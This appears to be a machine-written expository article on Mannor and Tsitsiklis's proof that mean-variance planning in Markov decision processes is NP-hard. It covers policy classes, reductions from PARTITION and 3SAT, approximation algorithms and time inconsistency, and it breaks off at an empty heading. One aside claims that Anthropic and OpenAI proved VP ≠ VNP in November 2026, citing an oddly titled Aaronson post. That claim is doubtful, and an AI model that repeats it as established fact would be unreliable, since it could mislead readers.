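# Mannor and Tsitsiklis on the hardness of mean-variance optimization in Markov decision processes

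## The problem: a high total reward with little variation

A Markov decision process (MDP) models a sequence of decisions under uncertainty. At each step, the decision maker observes the current state and picks an action. The state and action determine the probabilities of the reward and the next state. The usual aim is to maximize the expected total reward, and fast methods for doing so have existed for decades. Many decision makers also want the total to vary little from one run to the next. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, proved that planning for both at once is NP-hard, which means, roughly, that no efficient algorithm can handle every case unless a famous conjecture in computer science is false. Their result holds even when the decision maker knows every probability in the model.

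### A fund manager's year

One of their examples is a fund manager whose clients judge a single year's return by its mean and variance. If the manager rebalances the portfolio once a month, the problem is an MDP with a horizon T of twelve steps. The state describes the portfolio and the market, the action is a set of trades, and the reward is the month's gain or loss. The total reward, W, is the sum of the twelve monthly rewards. Mannor and Tsitsiklis assume finitely many states, actions and possible rewards, with rational numbers throughout, so that a computer can read the whole model as input. If no single reward exceeds K in absolute value, W lies between −KT and KT.

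A policy is a rule that tells the manager which action to take. A Markov policy, the simplest kind, uses only the time and the current state. If the manager cares only about the expected total, E[W], some Markov policy is optimal, and dynamic programming finds it by working backward. For each state in the last month, the manager picks the trades with the highest expected gain, and that gain becomes the state's value. One month earlier, the manager picks the trades that maximize the expected gain plus the expected value of the next state, and so on back to January. This works because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, and because the best way to go on from a state does not depend on how the manager got there. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, an earlier paper by Christos Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, notes that dynamic programming solves such finite-horizon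 problems in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the input.

Variance may be a poor way for clients to judge a fund, because it counts good surprises as heavily as bad ones. In the later journal version of their work, *Algorithmic aspects of mean–variance optimization in Markov decision processes* (2013), Mannor and Tsitsiklis concede that a variance limit can lead an investor to turn down a guaranteed profit because its size is uncertain. With a limit of zero, for example, an investor would have to reject an investment that pays either 1 or 3 but could accept one that pays nothing. They are more confident about using variance in engineering. A factory that deposits a material on a surface may want as much material as possible on each part, and also want the parts to be similar.

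### Why the variance does not add up step by step

The variance of the total is

Var(W) = E[W²] − (E[W])².

The first term is manageable. Squaring a sum of monthly gains multiplies gains from different months together, so the amount W² increases in March depends on the gains in January and February. A planner can handle this by including the running total in the state. Mannor and Tsitsiklis call the pair of current state and reward collected so far the augmented state. The final augmented state determines W² at the end of the year, so backward induction can treat W² like any other final reward.

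The second term causes the trouble because it is the square of an average over every course the year might take, including courses that are no longer possible by the time of a given decision. Suppose a coin toss leads to state y or state z. At y the total is 0. At z the planner chooses between a gamble that yields +1 or −1 with equal chance and a sure payment of 10. Seen from z alone, the sure payment has the lower variance, 0 against 1. Seen from the start, the sure payment gives a total of 0 or 10 and a variance of 25, while the gamble gives a variance of only 1/2. Now suppose y yields 10 instead. The sure payment at z then brings the overall variance down to 0, and the gamble raises it to 25.5. The planner therefore cannot determine which choice at z keeps the variance low before settling what happens at y.

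The difficulty was known before 2011. Sobel (1982), in *The variance of discounted Markov decision processes*, derived formulas for the variance in problems where later rewards count for less, and discussed the obstacles to using them in an algorithm that maximizes the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor (2012), in *Policy Gradients with Variance Related Risk Criteria*, credit that paper with recognizing that standard dynamic programming cannot handle the trade-off between mean and variance. A later survey, *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradient Search* (2018), explains that the equation for the variance lacks monotonicity. Monotonicity holds in ordinary planning, where improving what follows a later state can never make things worse from an earlier one, but it fails in the example above.

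The variance of a fixed policy is easy to compute. Tamar and colleagues give an equation for tasks that end and whose rewards depend only on the state. The variance from a state equals the average variance from the next states, plus the spread among the expected totals from those next states. In the example, the gamble at z gives an average variance of 1/2 and no spread, and the sure payment gives an average variance of 0 and a spread of 25. A computer can solve these equations by ordinary linear algebra. Finding the best policy is harder, because every change of policy at one state also changes the spread at the states before it. Xia and Yu (2025) start from the same obstacle in *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*. They attribute the failure of dynamic programming to the fact that the variance cannot be written as a sum of terms that each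 depend only on the current state and action.

### The exact question

Complexity theory works most easily with yes-or-no questions, so Mannor and Tsitsiklis pose the problem in that form. Given an MDP, a target λ for the mean and a limit v on the variance, they ask whether a policy exists with E[W] ≥ λ and Var(W) ≤ v. The fund manager, for example, might ask whether any way of rebalancing earns at least 6 on average with a variance of at most 4.

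This form loses nothing important, because anyone who could answer the question quickly could also find the highest mean under a variance limit, to any desired precision. They could ask about a target mean in the middle of the possible range, move to the upper or lower half depending on the answer, and repeat. The same method finds the lowest variance for a required mean.

The hardness results use three terms. **P** is the class of problems that computers can solve in polynomial time. **NP** is the class of yes-or-no problems in which a computer can check a proposed proof of a "yes" in polynomial time, even if finding the proof may take very long. A problem is **NP-hard** if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP, and P would equal NP. Most experts think that P and NP differ. In November 2026 Anthropic and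 OpenAI each proved an algebraic analogue, VP ≠ VNP, which Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes as a long-standing warm-up for P ≠ NP. Nobody has proved P ≠ NP itself, so hardness results still include the condition "unless P equals NP".

A **pseudopolynomial** algorithm has a running time that is polynomial in the values of the input numbers, rather than in their number of digits. Writing down a reward of a million takes only three more digits than writing down a thousand, but an algorithm whose running time is proportional to the largest reward takes a thousand times as long. Such an algorithm is practical only when the rewards are small whole numbers. A problem is **strongly NP-hard** if it stays NP-hard even when all the numbers are small, in which case it has no pseudopolynomial algorithm unless P equals NP. Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that their question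 is NP-hard for every kind of policy they consider, and strongly NP-hard for Markov policies.

### What a policy may use

In ordinary planning, Markov policies do as well as any others, but with a variance limit the kind of policy matters a good deal. Mannor and Tsitsiklis compare Markov policies with two richer kinds. A reward-tracking policy uses the time, the current state and the reward collected so far. A full-history policy may use every past state, action and reward. Each kind has a deterministic form, which always picks the same action in the same circumstances, and a randomized form, which may choose at random. In the table, "better" means that the richer class can meet every pair of targets the poorer one can, and in some models can also meet a pair the poorer one cannot.

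| Policy class | The action may depend on | Without randomization | With randomization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov | time, current state | the weakest class | weaker than reward-tracking |
| Reward-tracking | also the reward so far | better than Markov | better than Markov |
| Full history | everything that has happened | better than reward-tracking | no better than reward-tracking |

Randomization improves all three classes of policy (Theorem 1), as an example with a single decision shows. Action a always gives a reward of 0. Action b gives a reward with mean 1 and variance 1, such as 0 or 2 with equal chance. The variance may not exceed 1/2, so a deterministic policy must choose a, and its mean reward is 0. If a policy instead chooses b with probability p, its mean reward is p. The expected square of the reward under b is its variance plus its squared mean, which is 2, so the expected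 square overall is 2p and the variance is 2p − p². At p = 1/4 the variance is 7/16, which is within the limit, and the mean is 1/4, higher than any deterministic policy can achieve within the limit. The best possible p is 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.29.

The result is in a sense a trick, because the policy meets the variance limit only when judged before the coin toss. If the coin lands on b, the manager then faces a variance of 1, twice what the clients permitted.

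Randomization can also increase variance, as an example from Tamar and colleagues shows. A decision maker chooses twice between a reward of +1 and a reward of −1. Deterministic policies reach totals of −2, 0 and 2 with no variance. Every other mean between −2 and 2 requires randomization and therefore has some variance. As a result, the set of attainable pairs of mean and variance can be non-convex, whereas standard optimization methods assume a convex set.

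The manager needs coin tosses because of the variance limit. Suppose the manager instead maximizes the mean minus a fixed multiple c of the variance, which is called a variance penalty. In the example with a and b, the score is p − c(2p − p²). This curve bends upward, so its maximum is at p = 0 or p = 1, and tossing a coin doesn't help. Xia and Yu prove that under a variance penalty, some deterministic reward-tracking policy is always optimal. They use the fact that the variance is the smallest value of E[(W − y)²] over all numbers y. For any fixed y, the problem becomes ordinary planning on the augmented state, which has an optimal deterministic policy. The policy found for the best y is then optimal under the variance penalty. Mannor and Tsitsiklis note that randomization is also unnecessary for minimizing the variance with no target for the mean.

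More information also helps. A Markov policy, even a randomized one, cannot make later choices offset earlier luck, and the section on time inconsistency gives a two-step example of the resulting loss. The advantage of full history over reward tracking is more surprising. In the example for Theorem 2(b), the process first moves at random to one of two states, with probability p for the first. Neither state gives any reward, and both lead to the same third state, where the choice is again between a and b with a limit of 1/2. Both routes reach this state with a running total of 0, so a deterministic reward-tracking policy must make the same choice after either route, and only a is within the limit. A full-history policy can choose b after the first route and a after the second. For small p, it stays within the limit and earns some reward.

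The route the process took does not affect the reward from a or b, so the policy uses it only as a substitute for a coin flip. Theorem 6 shows that if policies can randomize, those that use the full history can do no better than reward-tracking ones. For any full-history policy, the proof uses the frequency with which the policy picks each action at each time and augmented state. A randomized reward-tracking policy can pick its actions with the same frequencies. It then reaches every augmented state with the same probability, including those at the end, so the total reward has the same distribution and therefore the same mean and variance.

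This shrinks the search considerably, because the fund manager needs to remember only the return so far, not the rest of the year's history. Mannor and Tsitsiklis conclude that there is no reason to study the other classes further. That is right as far as performance goes, though clients may object to trades chosen at random. Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2013), in *Trading Performance for Stability in Markov Decision Processes*, looked beyond finite horizons to long-run average rewards and found that a policy also needs randomization and memory there to meet bounds on both mean and variance.

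### Three versions of the paper

The work exists in three versions, all with the same theorems. Mannor and Tsitsiklis released a full text with all the proofs as a preprint in April 2011. They shortened it for that year's International Conference on Machine Learning, and the conference paper cites the preprint for the proofs of the first four theorems, which include both hardness results. They submitted the journal version to the *European Journal of Operational Research* in June 2011, and it appeared in 2013. In it they added a discussion of earlier literature, much of which either measures variation differently or gives formulations without settling how long they take to solve, and wrote that they knew of no previous complexity results on the problem. They also repaired the proof for one of their approximation algorithms, which had relied on an inequality between squares that can fail when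 the mean is negative, by shifting all rewards so that none is below zero.

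## Why the exact problem is hard, and what can still be computed

Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove hardness by encoding a known NP-hard problem as a planning problem, which makes the planning problem NP-hard too. The known problem is to decide whether a list of positive integers can be split into two groups with equal sums. They call it SUBSET SUM in the 2011 text and PARTITION in the journal version. PARTITION is the more usual name, since SUBSET SUM normally refers to finding a group with a given sum.

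### Splitting a list of integers

The proof of Theorem 3 turns a list of n integers into an MDP with n + 1 steps. The first step gives no reward, and a fair coin decides what follows. On heads, the run ends with a total reward of 0. On tails, the decision maker goes through the list and chooses whether to add each integer to the total or subtract it. Nothing after the coin toss is random. The target mean is low enough that every policy meets it, so the problem is to decide whether some policy has zero variance.

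If the list splits into two groups with equal sums, the decision maker can gain one group and lose the other. The total is then 0 after both heads and tails, so the variance is zero. Conversely, a policy with zero variance must end at 0 after tails, because it ends at 0 after heads. The integers it gains then have the same sum as the integers it loses, so the list splits. The proof needs the early exit on heads because without it, the decision maker could gain every integer and get the same total every time.

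With the list (3, 1, 2), gaining 3 and losing 1 and 2 gives 0, so zero variance is possible. The list (1, 1, 4) sums to 6, but no group of its members adds up to half of that, so the decision maker can get no closer to 0 than 4 − 1 − 1 = 2. The total is then 0 after heads and 2 after tails, with a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. Randomizing can't reduce the variance further. If X is the total after tails, the variance is E[X²]/2 − (E[X])²/4, which is at least E[X²]/4, and this is at least 1 because X² is never below 4.

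This MDP takes hardly longer to write down than the list, but the number of ways to choose gains and losses doubles with every added integer. The argument covers every kind of policy, because memory doesn't help when nothing is random after the toss, and a randomized policy has zero variance only if every sequence of choices it might make ends at 0. In the journal version, Mannor and Tsitsiklis add that the problem stays hard when all rewards are positive, since adding the same constant to the reward at every step leaves the variance unchanged.

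### Small rewards do not help Markov policies

The lists that are hard to solve contain large integers. When the integers are small, a computer can keep a table of the totals that are reachable after each step. For 100 integers of at most 1,000 each, for example, the running total always lies between −100,000 and 100,000. Restricting the rewards to small numbers does not make the problem easy for Markov policies, because Theorem 4 shows that it stays NP-hard even when every reward is −1, 0 or 1.

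The proof starts from 3SAT, another NP-hard problem, which asks whether a formula's variables can be set to true or false so that every clause is true. An example of a clause is "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". For a formula with only this clause, the MDP again begins with a coin toss that ends half the runs at 0. The other runs move to a state for the clause, where the decision maker picks one of its three variables. The reward is +1 if the variable appears without "not" and −1 if it appears with "not". The run then moves to a state for that variable, where the decision maker chooses a reward of +1 or −1 and the run ends.

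Choosing −1 in a variable's state means "true", and choosing +1 means "false". Zero variance again requires a total of 0. If the decision maker picks x₁, they gain 1 and must then lose 1, which makes x₁ true and satisfies the clause. If they pick x₂, they lose 1 and must then gain 1, which makes x₂ false and also satisfies the clause.

With several clauses, the first step picks at random either the early exit or one of the clauses, and clauses that contain the same variable share its state. Suppose another clause contains "not x₁". A run from the first clause reaches the state for x₁ with +1 and needs −1, while a run from the other clause reaches it with −1 and needs +1. A Markov policy follows the same rule at that state in both runs, so x₁ cannot satisfy both clauses. Zero variance is therefore possible exactly when the formula has a solution.

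A policy that remembered its last reward could always cancel it, so it would reach zero variance for every formula, including those with no solution. The MDP would then no longer encode the formula. So the policies that are simplest to describe seem to be the hardest to optimize. They are hard to optimize even over a short horizon, because every run in this construction lasts at most three steps.

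### What a linear program can settle

Integer rewards limit the number of augmented states that a reward-tracking policy needs. If no reward exceeds K in absolute value, the total over T steps takes at most 2KT + 1 values, so there are at most 2KT + 1 augmented states for each original state. For example, a fund manager's problem with ten states, twelve monthly steps and integer rewards between −100 and 100 has at most 24,010 augmented states.

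The method of Mannor and Tsitsiklis uses the same frequencies as the proof of Theorem 6, with one unknown for each time, augmented state and action. The frequencies must be nonnegative, and the frequency of reaching an augmented state must match the frequencies of the earlier actions that can lead there and their probabilities of doing so. By Theorem 5, these linear conditions describe exactly what policies can achieve. A solution gives a policy that chooses each action in an augmented state with probability equal to the action's frequency there divided by the state's frequency.

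Let z(s, w) be the probability that a run ends in state s with total w. A policy has mean λ and variance at most v if

Σ w z(s, w) = λ  and  Σ w² z(s, w) ≤ v + λ².

Since λ is given, λ² is a constant, and both conditions are linear in the unknowns. Linear programming can therefore be used to check whether some policy has mean exactly λ and variance either at most v or exactly v. Both questions have pseudopolynomial algorithms (Theorem 7). Neither has a polynomial one unless P equals NP, because both include the puzzle about integers as a special case when λ and v are 0.

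### Zero variance as a game

Theorem 8 gives a pseudopolynomial algorithm for deciding whether any policy has zero variance. With integer rewards, such a policy always earns the same integer total reward k, so the algorithm tests every k from −KT to KT. For each k, it starts from the final states with total reward k and works backward, marking every augmented state where some action leads to a marked state under every outcome with positive probability.

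For the list (3, 1, 2) and k = 0, the running total before the last integer must be 2 or −2. Before the 1, it must be 1, 3, −1 or −3, and gaining or losing 3 at the start makes it 3 or −3. For (1, 1, 4), the total before the 4 must be 4 or −4, so before the second 1 it must be 3, 5, −3 or −5, but the first 1 can only make it 1 or −1.

In both versions of the paper, Mannor and Tsitsiklis remark that the proof of Theorem 3 shows this problem to be NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard and belongs to NP. This is right for the puzzle about integers, where a list of gains and losses is a short proof of a "yes" answer. In a general MDP, however, the policy needs an action for every situation that random events might produce. If each of the amounts 1, 2, 4 and so on is randomly either added or not over 30 steps, the running total can take more than a billion values, and a full description of the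 policy may need an action for each.

Haase and Kiefer (2014), in *The Odds of Staying on Budget*, analyze a game of this kind. The decision maker and chance take turns adding or skipping given numbers, and the decision maker wants to guarantee that the sum equals a target. Haase and Kiefer show that deciding whether this is possible is PSPACE-hard, even in models without cycles. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. It contains NP, and most experts think it is larger.

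An early exit that yields the target with probability 1/2 turns this game into a question about zero variance, as in Theorem 3. Deciding whether zero variance is possible is therefore also PSPACE-hard, and it can be NP-complete only if NP = PSPACE. The remark is too strong if it is meant to cover all MDPs, but this does not affect Theorem 3, which states only NP-hardness. *Demonic variance and a non-determinism score for Markov decision processes* (2024) also cites the 2011 result as NP-hardness.

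### Why "at least" is harder than "exactly"

The original problem requires a mean of at least λ, so the mean is an unknown. The variance condition contains the square of the mean, which a linear program cannot handle.

The decision maker who chooses twice between +1 and −1 can guarantee a total of −2, 0 or 2. The corresponding pairs of mean and E[W²] are (−2, 4), (0, 0) and (2, 4), and randomizing among them fills in the triangle with these corners. The attainable pairs of mean and E[W²] always form a polygon in this way. At a mean of 1, the lowest point of the triangle is (1, 2), so the lowest variance is 2 − 1² = 1. The set of attainable pairs of mean and variance is therefore not convex, because it contains (0, 0) and (2, 0) but not their midpoint (1, 0).

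Between means of 0 and 2, the lowest variance at mean m is 2m − m², which rises from zero and then falls back to zero. In larger problems, the curve of lowest variances bulges upward over every edge along the bottom of the polygon. The lowest variance among means of at least λ must therefore occur at a corner or at λ itself. Checking these points would solve the problem exactly, but there may be exponentially many corners. Mannor and Tsitsiklis found no pseudopolynomial algorithm, even for the simpler question of whether any policy keeps the variance below a given positive number.

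The *largest* possible variance is easier to find. As a function on the polygon, the variance has a single peak, so an algorithm can find the maximum in pseudopolynomial time when rewards are integers. In the example, the maximum is 4, which comes from a coin toss between −2 and 2. *Demonic variance and a non-determinism score for Markov decision processes* gives an exponential-time algorithm for the maximal variance of accumulated rewards outside the finite-horizon setting.

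### Approximate answers

The algorithm in Theorem 9 handles the unknown squared mean by dividing the possible means into short intervals. For each interval, a linear program finds the smallest E[W²] among policies whose mean lies in it. The algorithm subtracts the square of the interval's upper end from this value, which slightly underestimates the variance. It then takes the smallest estimate among the intervals that contain the target mean or lie above it. In the ±1 example, the smallest E[W²] for means between 1 and 1.1 is 2, so the estimate is 2 − 1.21 = 0.79, while the true lowest variance in that interval is 0.99. With intervals of width δ, the error in the variance is at most 3δKT, so narrower intervals can achieve any desired precision but require more linear programs.

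Let v*(λ) be the lowest variance at a mean of at least λ. The algorithm's answer v̂(λ) satisfies

v*(λ − ν) − ε ≤ v̂(λ) ≤ v*(λ + ν) + ε,

where ε is the permitted error in the variance and ν the permitted error in the target mean. The running time is polynomial in the number of states and actions, T, K, 1/ε and 1/ν.

The slack in the target mean can matter a great deal. Suppose one action gives a reward of 0, and another gives 100 with probability 0.501 and −100 otherwise. The second action has a mean of only 0.2 but a variance of almost 10,000. Raising the target mean from 0 to 0.2 raises the lowest variance from 0 to almost 10,000, so an answer that may miss the target by 0.2 is nearly useless here. A planner who cares about such cases needs a much smaller ν, which increases the running time.

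The journal version also explains how to get a policy from the estimate. The planner recovers the frequencies for the chosen interval and writes them as a mixture of deterministic policies. Drawing one of these policies at random at the start gives a variance within ε of the estimate.

Theorem 10 extends the guarantee to rewards that are not integers by rounding every reward down to a multiple of a small unit. After rounding, a reward-tracking policy can no longer use the exact running total. The proof shows that the lost digits could serve only as a source of random numbers, which a randomized policy already has.

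Dividing all rewards by K makes the largest reward 1, so the running time in the theorem no longer depends on K. The algorithm therefore runs in polynomial time when the allowed error is a fixed fraction of K in the mean and of K² in the variance.

Mannor and Tsitsiklis also outline a dynamic program that they expect to be faster in practice. For each augmented state, it stores the set of attainable pairs of mean and E[W²] instead of a single value. At the end of a run with total w, this set is the single point (w, w²). One step earlier, each action gives a weighted average of the sets that may follow, and randomizing among actions adds the points between these averages. In the ±1 example, a running total of 1 gives the segment from (0, 0) to (2, 4), a running total of −1 gives the segment from (−2, 4) to (0, 0), and at the start the two segments span the triangle. The number of corners can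 grow exponentially, but replacing each polygon with a simpler one that has about 1/ε corners limits both the computation and the total error.

### A penalty instead of a limit

The decision maker could also drop the limit and maximize the mean minus c times the variance. Piribauer, Sankur and Baier (2022) study this objective in *The variance-penalized stochastic shortest path problem*, for models with nonnegative rewards and no fixed horizon, where a run lasts until it reaches a goal state. They prove that some deterministic policy is always optimal. If a policy follows one plan with probability p and another with probability 1 − p, its variance is the weighted average of the two variances plus p(1 − p) times the squared difference between the two means. This extra term never raises the objective, so at least one of the plans does as well alone as the mixture does.

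Under a limit, the best policy may have to randomize, as in the earlier example with actions a and b. No value of c makes that policy optimal, so trying many values of c is not a reliable way to solve the problem with a limit.

The general problem is still hard with the penalty. Piribauer and colleagues prove that deciding whether the best score reaches a given number is PSPACE-hard for models without cycles and EXPTIME-hard in general. An EXPTIME-hard problem has no polynomial-time algorithm, even if P equals NP. Their proof starts from Haase and Kiefer's question about hitting a target sum exactly and adds an early exit that yields the target. With a large enough c, only a policy with zero variance can then score as much as the target.

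Mannor and Tsitsiklis also show that the question is in NEXPTIME, meaning that a computer can check a proposed proof of a "yes" in exponential time. Their argument uses the fact that an optimal policy collects as little further reward as possible once the total passes a certain bound. For example, let c = 1, and suppose a run collects 0, 1, 2 and so on with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, after which the decision maker may take one more unit for certain. Always taking it gives a mean of 2, a variance of 2 and a score of 0. Taking it only when the total is 0 or 1 lowers the mean to 1.75 but raises the score to about 0.56. Because an optimal policy's behavior above the bound is fixed, only finitely many policies remain to compare.

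Xia and Yu offer a faster method for problems with a fixed horizon, but it does not always find the global optimum. It starts with a guess y, finds the policy that maximizes E[W] − c E[(W − y)²], replaces y with the mean of W under that policy, and repeats. They prove that this reaches a local optimum in finitely many rounds, and a global one under an extra condition that a standard portfolio problem satisfies. In their experiments, it found the global optimum for portfolios and for controlling a queue, but only local optima for managing an inventory.

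In the ±1 example, the method can get stuck at a poor solution. With c = 1 and a first guess of y = 0, the best policy for that y has a total of 0, so y stays at 0 and the score is 0. A first guess of 2 leads to a guaranteed total of 2 and a score of 2. When rewards are small integers, a planner can avoid this problem by trying evenly spaced values of y across the whole range. With a spacing of δ, the final score is at most cδ²/4 below the optimum, because some value of y lies within δ/2 of the optimal policy's mean.

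### The open questions

Mannor and Tsitsiklis left four questions about complexity open in 2011 and repeated them in 2013:

- Can a pseudopolynomial algorithm find the lowest variance for a required mean, or the highest mean under a variance limit, exactly?
- Can a polynomial or pseudopolynomial algorithm find either of them to within a fixed error ε, with no slack in the target?
- Is it NP-hard to compute the approximation v̂(λ), which does allow slack in the target?
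- Can a pseudopolynomial algorithm find the smallest possible variance when there is no requirement on the mean?

None of the later papers discussed here answers the question about exact solutions. Piribauer and colleagues list combining a minimum mean with a maximum variance as future work for their own models.

The proof of Theorem 3 also seems to rule out a polynomial algorithm that finds the lowest variance to within a small fixed error, unless P equals NP, though the paper doesn't draw this conclusion. In the proof's construction, the lowest variance is 0 if a list of integers splits and at least 1/4 if it doesn't, so an algorithm with an error below 1/8 could tell the two cases apart. This leaves only the pseudopolynomial half of the second question open. Computing v̂(λ) with such an error is also NP-hard, even with slack in the target, because the target can be set so low that every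 policy meets it. When rewards are integers, trying evenly spaced values of y approximates the smallest possible variance to any precision in pseudopolynomial time, and only the complexity of computing it exactly remains open.

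## Time inconsistency: when the best plan is later abandoned

A decision maker who has found an optimal policy may not want to follow it to the end. Mannor and Tsitsiklis remark that someone who has received unexpectedly large early rewards may seek losses, because a total far above the mean adds to the variance. This cannot happen in ordinary planning, where Bellman's principle of optimality holds: if a policy is optimal from the start, the rest of it is optimal from every state it reaches. The principle fails under a variance limit, so a plan that is best at the start may no longer be best by the same criterion at a later step. Economists call this time inconsistency.

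### A sure gain refused

The example for Theorem 2(a) has two steps and a variance limit of zero. The decision maker can stop immediately with a total reward of 0 or take a gamble that gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability. After the gamble, they can accept or refuse a certain reward of 1.

A Markov policy's second choice does not depend on how the gamble turned out, so if it gambles, the variance of its total reward is at least the gamble's own 0.25. That exceeds the limit, so the policy has to stop with 0. A policy that tracks its reward can accept the 1 after a loss and refuse it after a win. Its total is then always 1, the highest mean possible under the limit.

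Mannor and Tsitsiklis use the example only to compare these two kinds of policy, but it also shows what happens when the decision maker reconsiders. After a win, accepting leads to a certain total of 2 and refusing to a certain total of 1. Neither choice involves any further variance, so by the original criterion accepting is now better. In a survey of time inconsistency, He and Zhou (2021), in *Who Are I*, describe three ways of dealing with such a conflict, which they trace to work by the economist Robert Strotz in the 1950s. Applied to the example, they give three different results:

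| Decision maker | Choices | Total | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precommitted: follows the initial plan | gambles, refuses the 1 after a win | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Naive: makes a new plan at every step | gambles, always accepts the 1 | 1 or 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Sophisticated: foresees their own later choices | stops at once | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sophisticated decision maker stops because they know they would accept the 1 after a win, which would break the limit. The naive one breaks the limit but never ends up with less than the precommitted one. He and Zhou argue that there is no common standard for ranking the three types. They cite a study of people who overvalue immediate rewards, in which sophisticated people acted too early and did worse in the long run than naive ones.

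The same conflict arises if, instead of facing a strict limit, the decision maker maximizes the mean minus c times the variance. Gambling and always accepting scores 1.5 − c/4, while gambling and refusing the 1 after a win scores 1, so planning to refuse is better at the start if c is above 2. After a win, accepting is still better. With c = 4, a sophisticated decision maker gambles, always accepts and scores 0.5. With c above 6, they stop and score 0.

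Anyone who prefers larger totals and maximizes the expected utility of the total would accept the 1 in every case. In the journal version, Mannor and Tsitsiklis describe behavior that conflicts with expected utility as seemingly "irrational", a word they did not use in the 2011 text. They also became more doubtful about using mean-variance optimization in finance. In 2011 they called it an important approach there, but in the journal version they call it a common one and say that its use in managing a fund over several periods is debatable. They became firmer about its use in engineering, where they now call it "definitely a meaningful objective".

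The example suggests why the two fields differ. A factory that wants uniform parts should stop adding material to a part that has enough, even if more material is free. But a fund's clients have little reason to want their manager to turn down a sure gain in December because the year has gone well.

### Keeping to the first plan

Mannor and Tsitsiklis judge a policy once, from the start, so they study precommitment. The best argument for precommitment is that no other plan scores higher by the criterion the decision maker chose. If that criterion describes what the decision maker wants from the whole process, a later temptation to switch plans is no reason to do so. Cong and Oosterlee (2016) note that precommitment fits pension plans well. It is also easy to implement in a machine that runs a stored policy.

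*Time-Consistency in the Mean-Variance Problem* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) gives a formula for the precommitted plan in a standard portfolio problem. With a single risky asset, the investor sets a target path for wealth at the start, then in each period invests in the asset in proportion to how far wealth is below the target. The investor therefore takes less risk after gains. If a very large gain takes wealth past the target, the plan is to bet against the asset, even though doing so loses money on average. Mannor and Tsitsiklis describe this loss-seeking behavior.

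The main objection is that the investor experiences only one of the many paths the plan averaged over, a point Cong and Oosterlee attribute to Basak and Chabakauri's *Dynamic mean-variance asset allocation* (2010). After the first period, an investor whose attitude to risk has not changed may want to abandon the plan, because the paths that justified it are no longer possible.

Lesmana and Pun (2021), in *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems*, add that events may not unfold as the decision maker expected, especially over a long horizon. They give the example of a program that learns online while acting for a person, and argue that it should stay open to revising its plan. This is a good reason to update a model of the world, but not a reason to drop the original criterion when the model was right.

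### Planning for one's own later choices

A sophisticated decision maker treats each later self as a separate player with its own interests. Strotz's advice, as Possamaï and Rossato (2025), in *Variance strikes back*, quote it, was to choose "the best plan among those that (they) will actually follow". The result is an equilibrium policy. Let Q(t, x, u) be the score, judged from time t and state x, of taking action u now and following the policy π afterward. Then π is an equilibrium policy if

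Q(t, x, π(t, x)) ≥ Q(t, x, u)

for every time, state and action. The last self has no successors and simply picks the best action. The self before it takes that choice as given, and so on back to the start.

Basak and Chabakauri were among the first to apply this idea to mean-variance portfolios, and derived an explicit solution by dynamic programming. Lesmana and Pun brought it to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy from experience. They build on equations that correct ordinary dynamic programming for the squared mean. When the state includes the running total and the score is the mean minus c times the variance, the correction is simple:

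score now = average score at the next step − c × variance of the next step's expected totals.

In the two-step example with c = 4, the scores after the gamble are 2 and 1, and the expected totals are the same. The average score is 1.5 and the variance of the expected totals is 0.25, so the score for gambling is 1.5 − 4 × 0.25 = 0.5, as before.

Ordinary policy iteration, which repeatedly replaces actions with better ones, is not guaranteed to make progress here, because a change that helps a later self may hurt an earlier one. Lesmana and Pun's method works backward from the last step to the first. At each step it compares the actions, assuming that later selves follow the revised policy, and it repeats the whole pass until the policy stops changing. They prove that the method converges to an equilibrium policy, and they used a portfolio problem to test versions that learn from simulated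 data.

An equilibrium policy needs no commitment device, but it usually scores worse by the initial criterion. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz measure the loss for an asset whose return each period is either four times the riskless interest rate or minus that rate, with equal probability. The score is twice the mean of final wealth, minus its variance. By their formulas, the precommitted plan scores 1.04ᴺ − 1 more over N periods than holding only the riskless bond, while the equilibrium plan scores 0.04N more. The plans tie over one period, but the gains are 0.48 and 0.40 over ten periods, and about 6.1 and 2.0 over fifty. The equilibrium plan does worse because it puts a fixed amount into the asset at each date, rather than adjusting that amount to offset earlier gains or losses.

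The loss can be much larger in related problems. In another of their examples, random shocks with mean zero move a position, and the cost is the control effort plus the square of the *expected* final position. Starting from 0, doing nothing has zero cost because the expected final position is 0. But once a shock has moved the position, a controller who replans expects to end away from 0 and uses effort to correct it. The cost of these corrections grows without bound as the shocks get larger.

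Researchers agree on the definition of an equilibrium policy in discrete time. Possamaï and Rossato report that there are several competing definitions in continuous time, where changing an action at a single instant has no effect. Under the most common one, a later self may still gain by deviating, while policies that meet a stricter definition do not always exist. They extend the theory to many players, each of whom has to anticipate the other players and their own later selves.

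### A probability distribution as the state

Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz show that dynamic programming works again if the state contains more information. They replace the investor's wealth with the probability distribution of wealth, and the action with a decision rule that gives an action for every level of wealth. The new model is deterministic because the current distribution and the rule determine the next distribution. The final score depends only on the final distribution, so Bellman's principle holds.

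In the two-step example, the state after the gamble is "0 or 1, each with probability 1/2". The rule "accept at 0, refuse at 1" guarantees a total of 1. This rule is optimal at the start, and it remains optimal after the gamble as long as the decision maker still takes both possible results into account.

This policy is the precommitted one, as Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz prove for an investor who starts with a known amount. The approach explains in what sense precommitment is consistent, but someone who has just won must still give equal weight to a loss that did not happen. The larger state is more natural when many cases exist at the same time. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz suggest interpreting it as a population of investors, and in a factory it could represent the amounts of material on all the parts.

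This requires a lot of computation. With 100 possible totals and two actions, each step has 2¹⁰⁰ deterministic decision rules, and the possible distributions form a continuum. Special structure can make the computation much easier. For example, if all shocks are normally distributed and the rules are linear, the mean and variance describe the whole distribution.

### Measuring risk one step at a time

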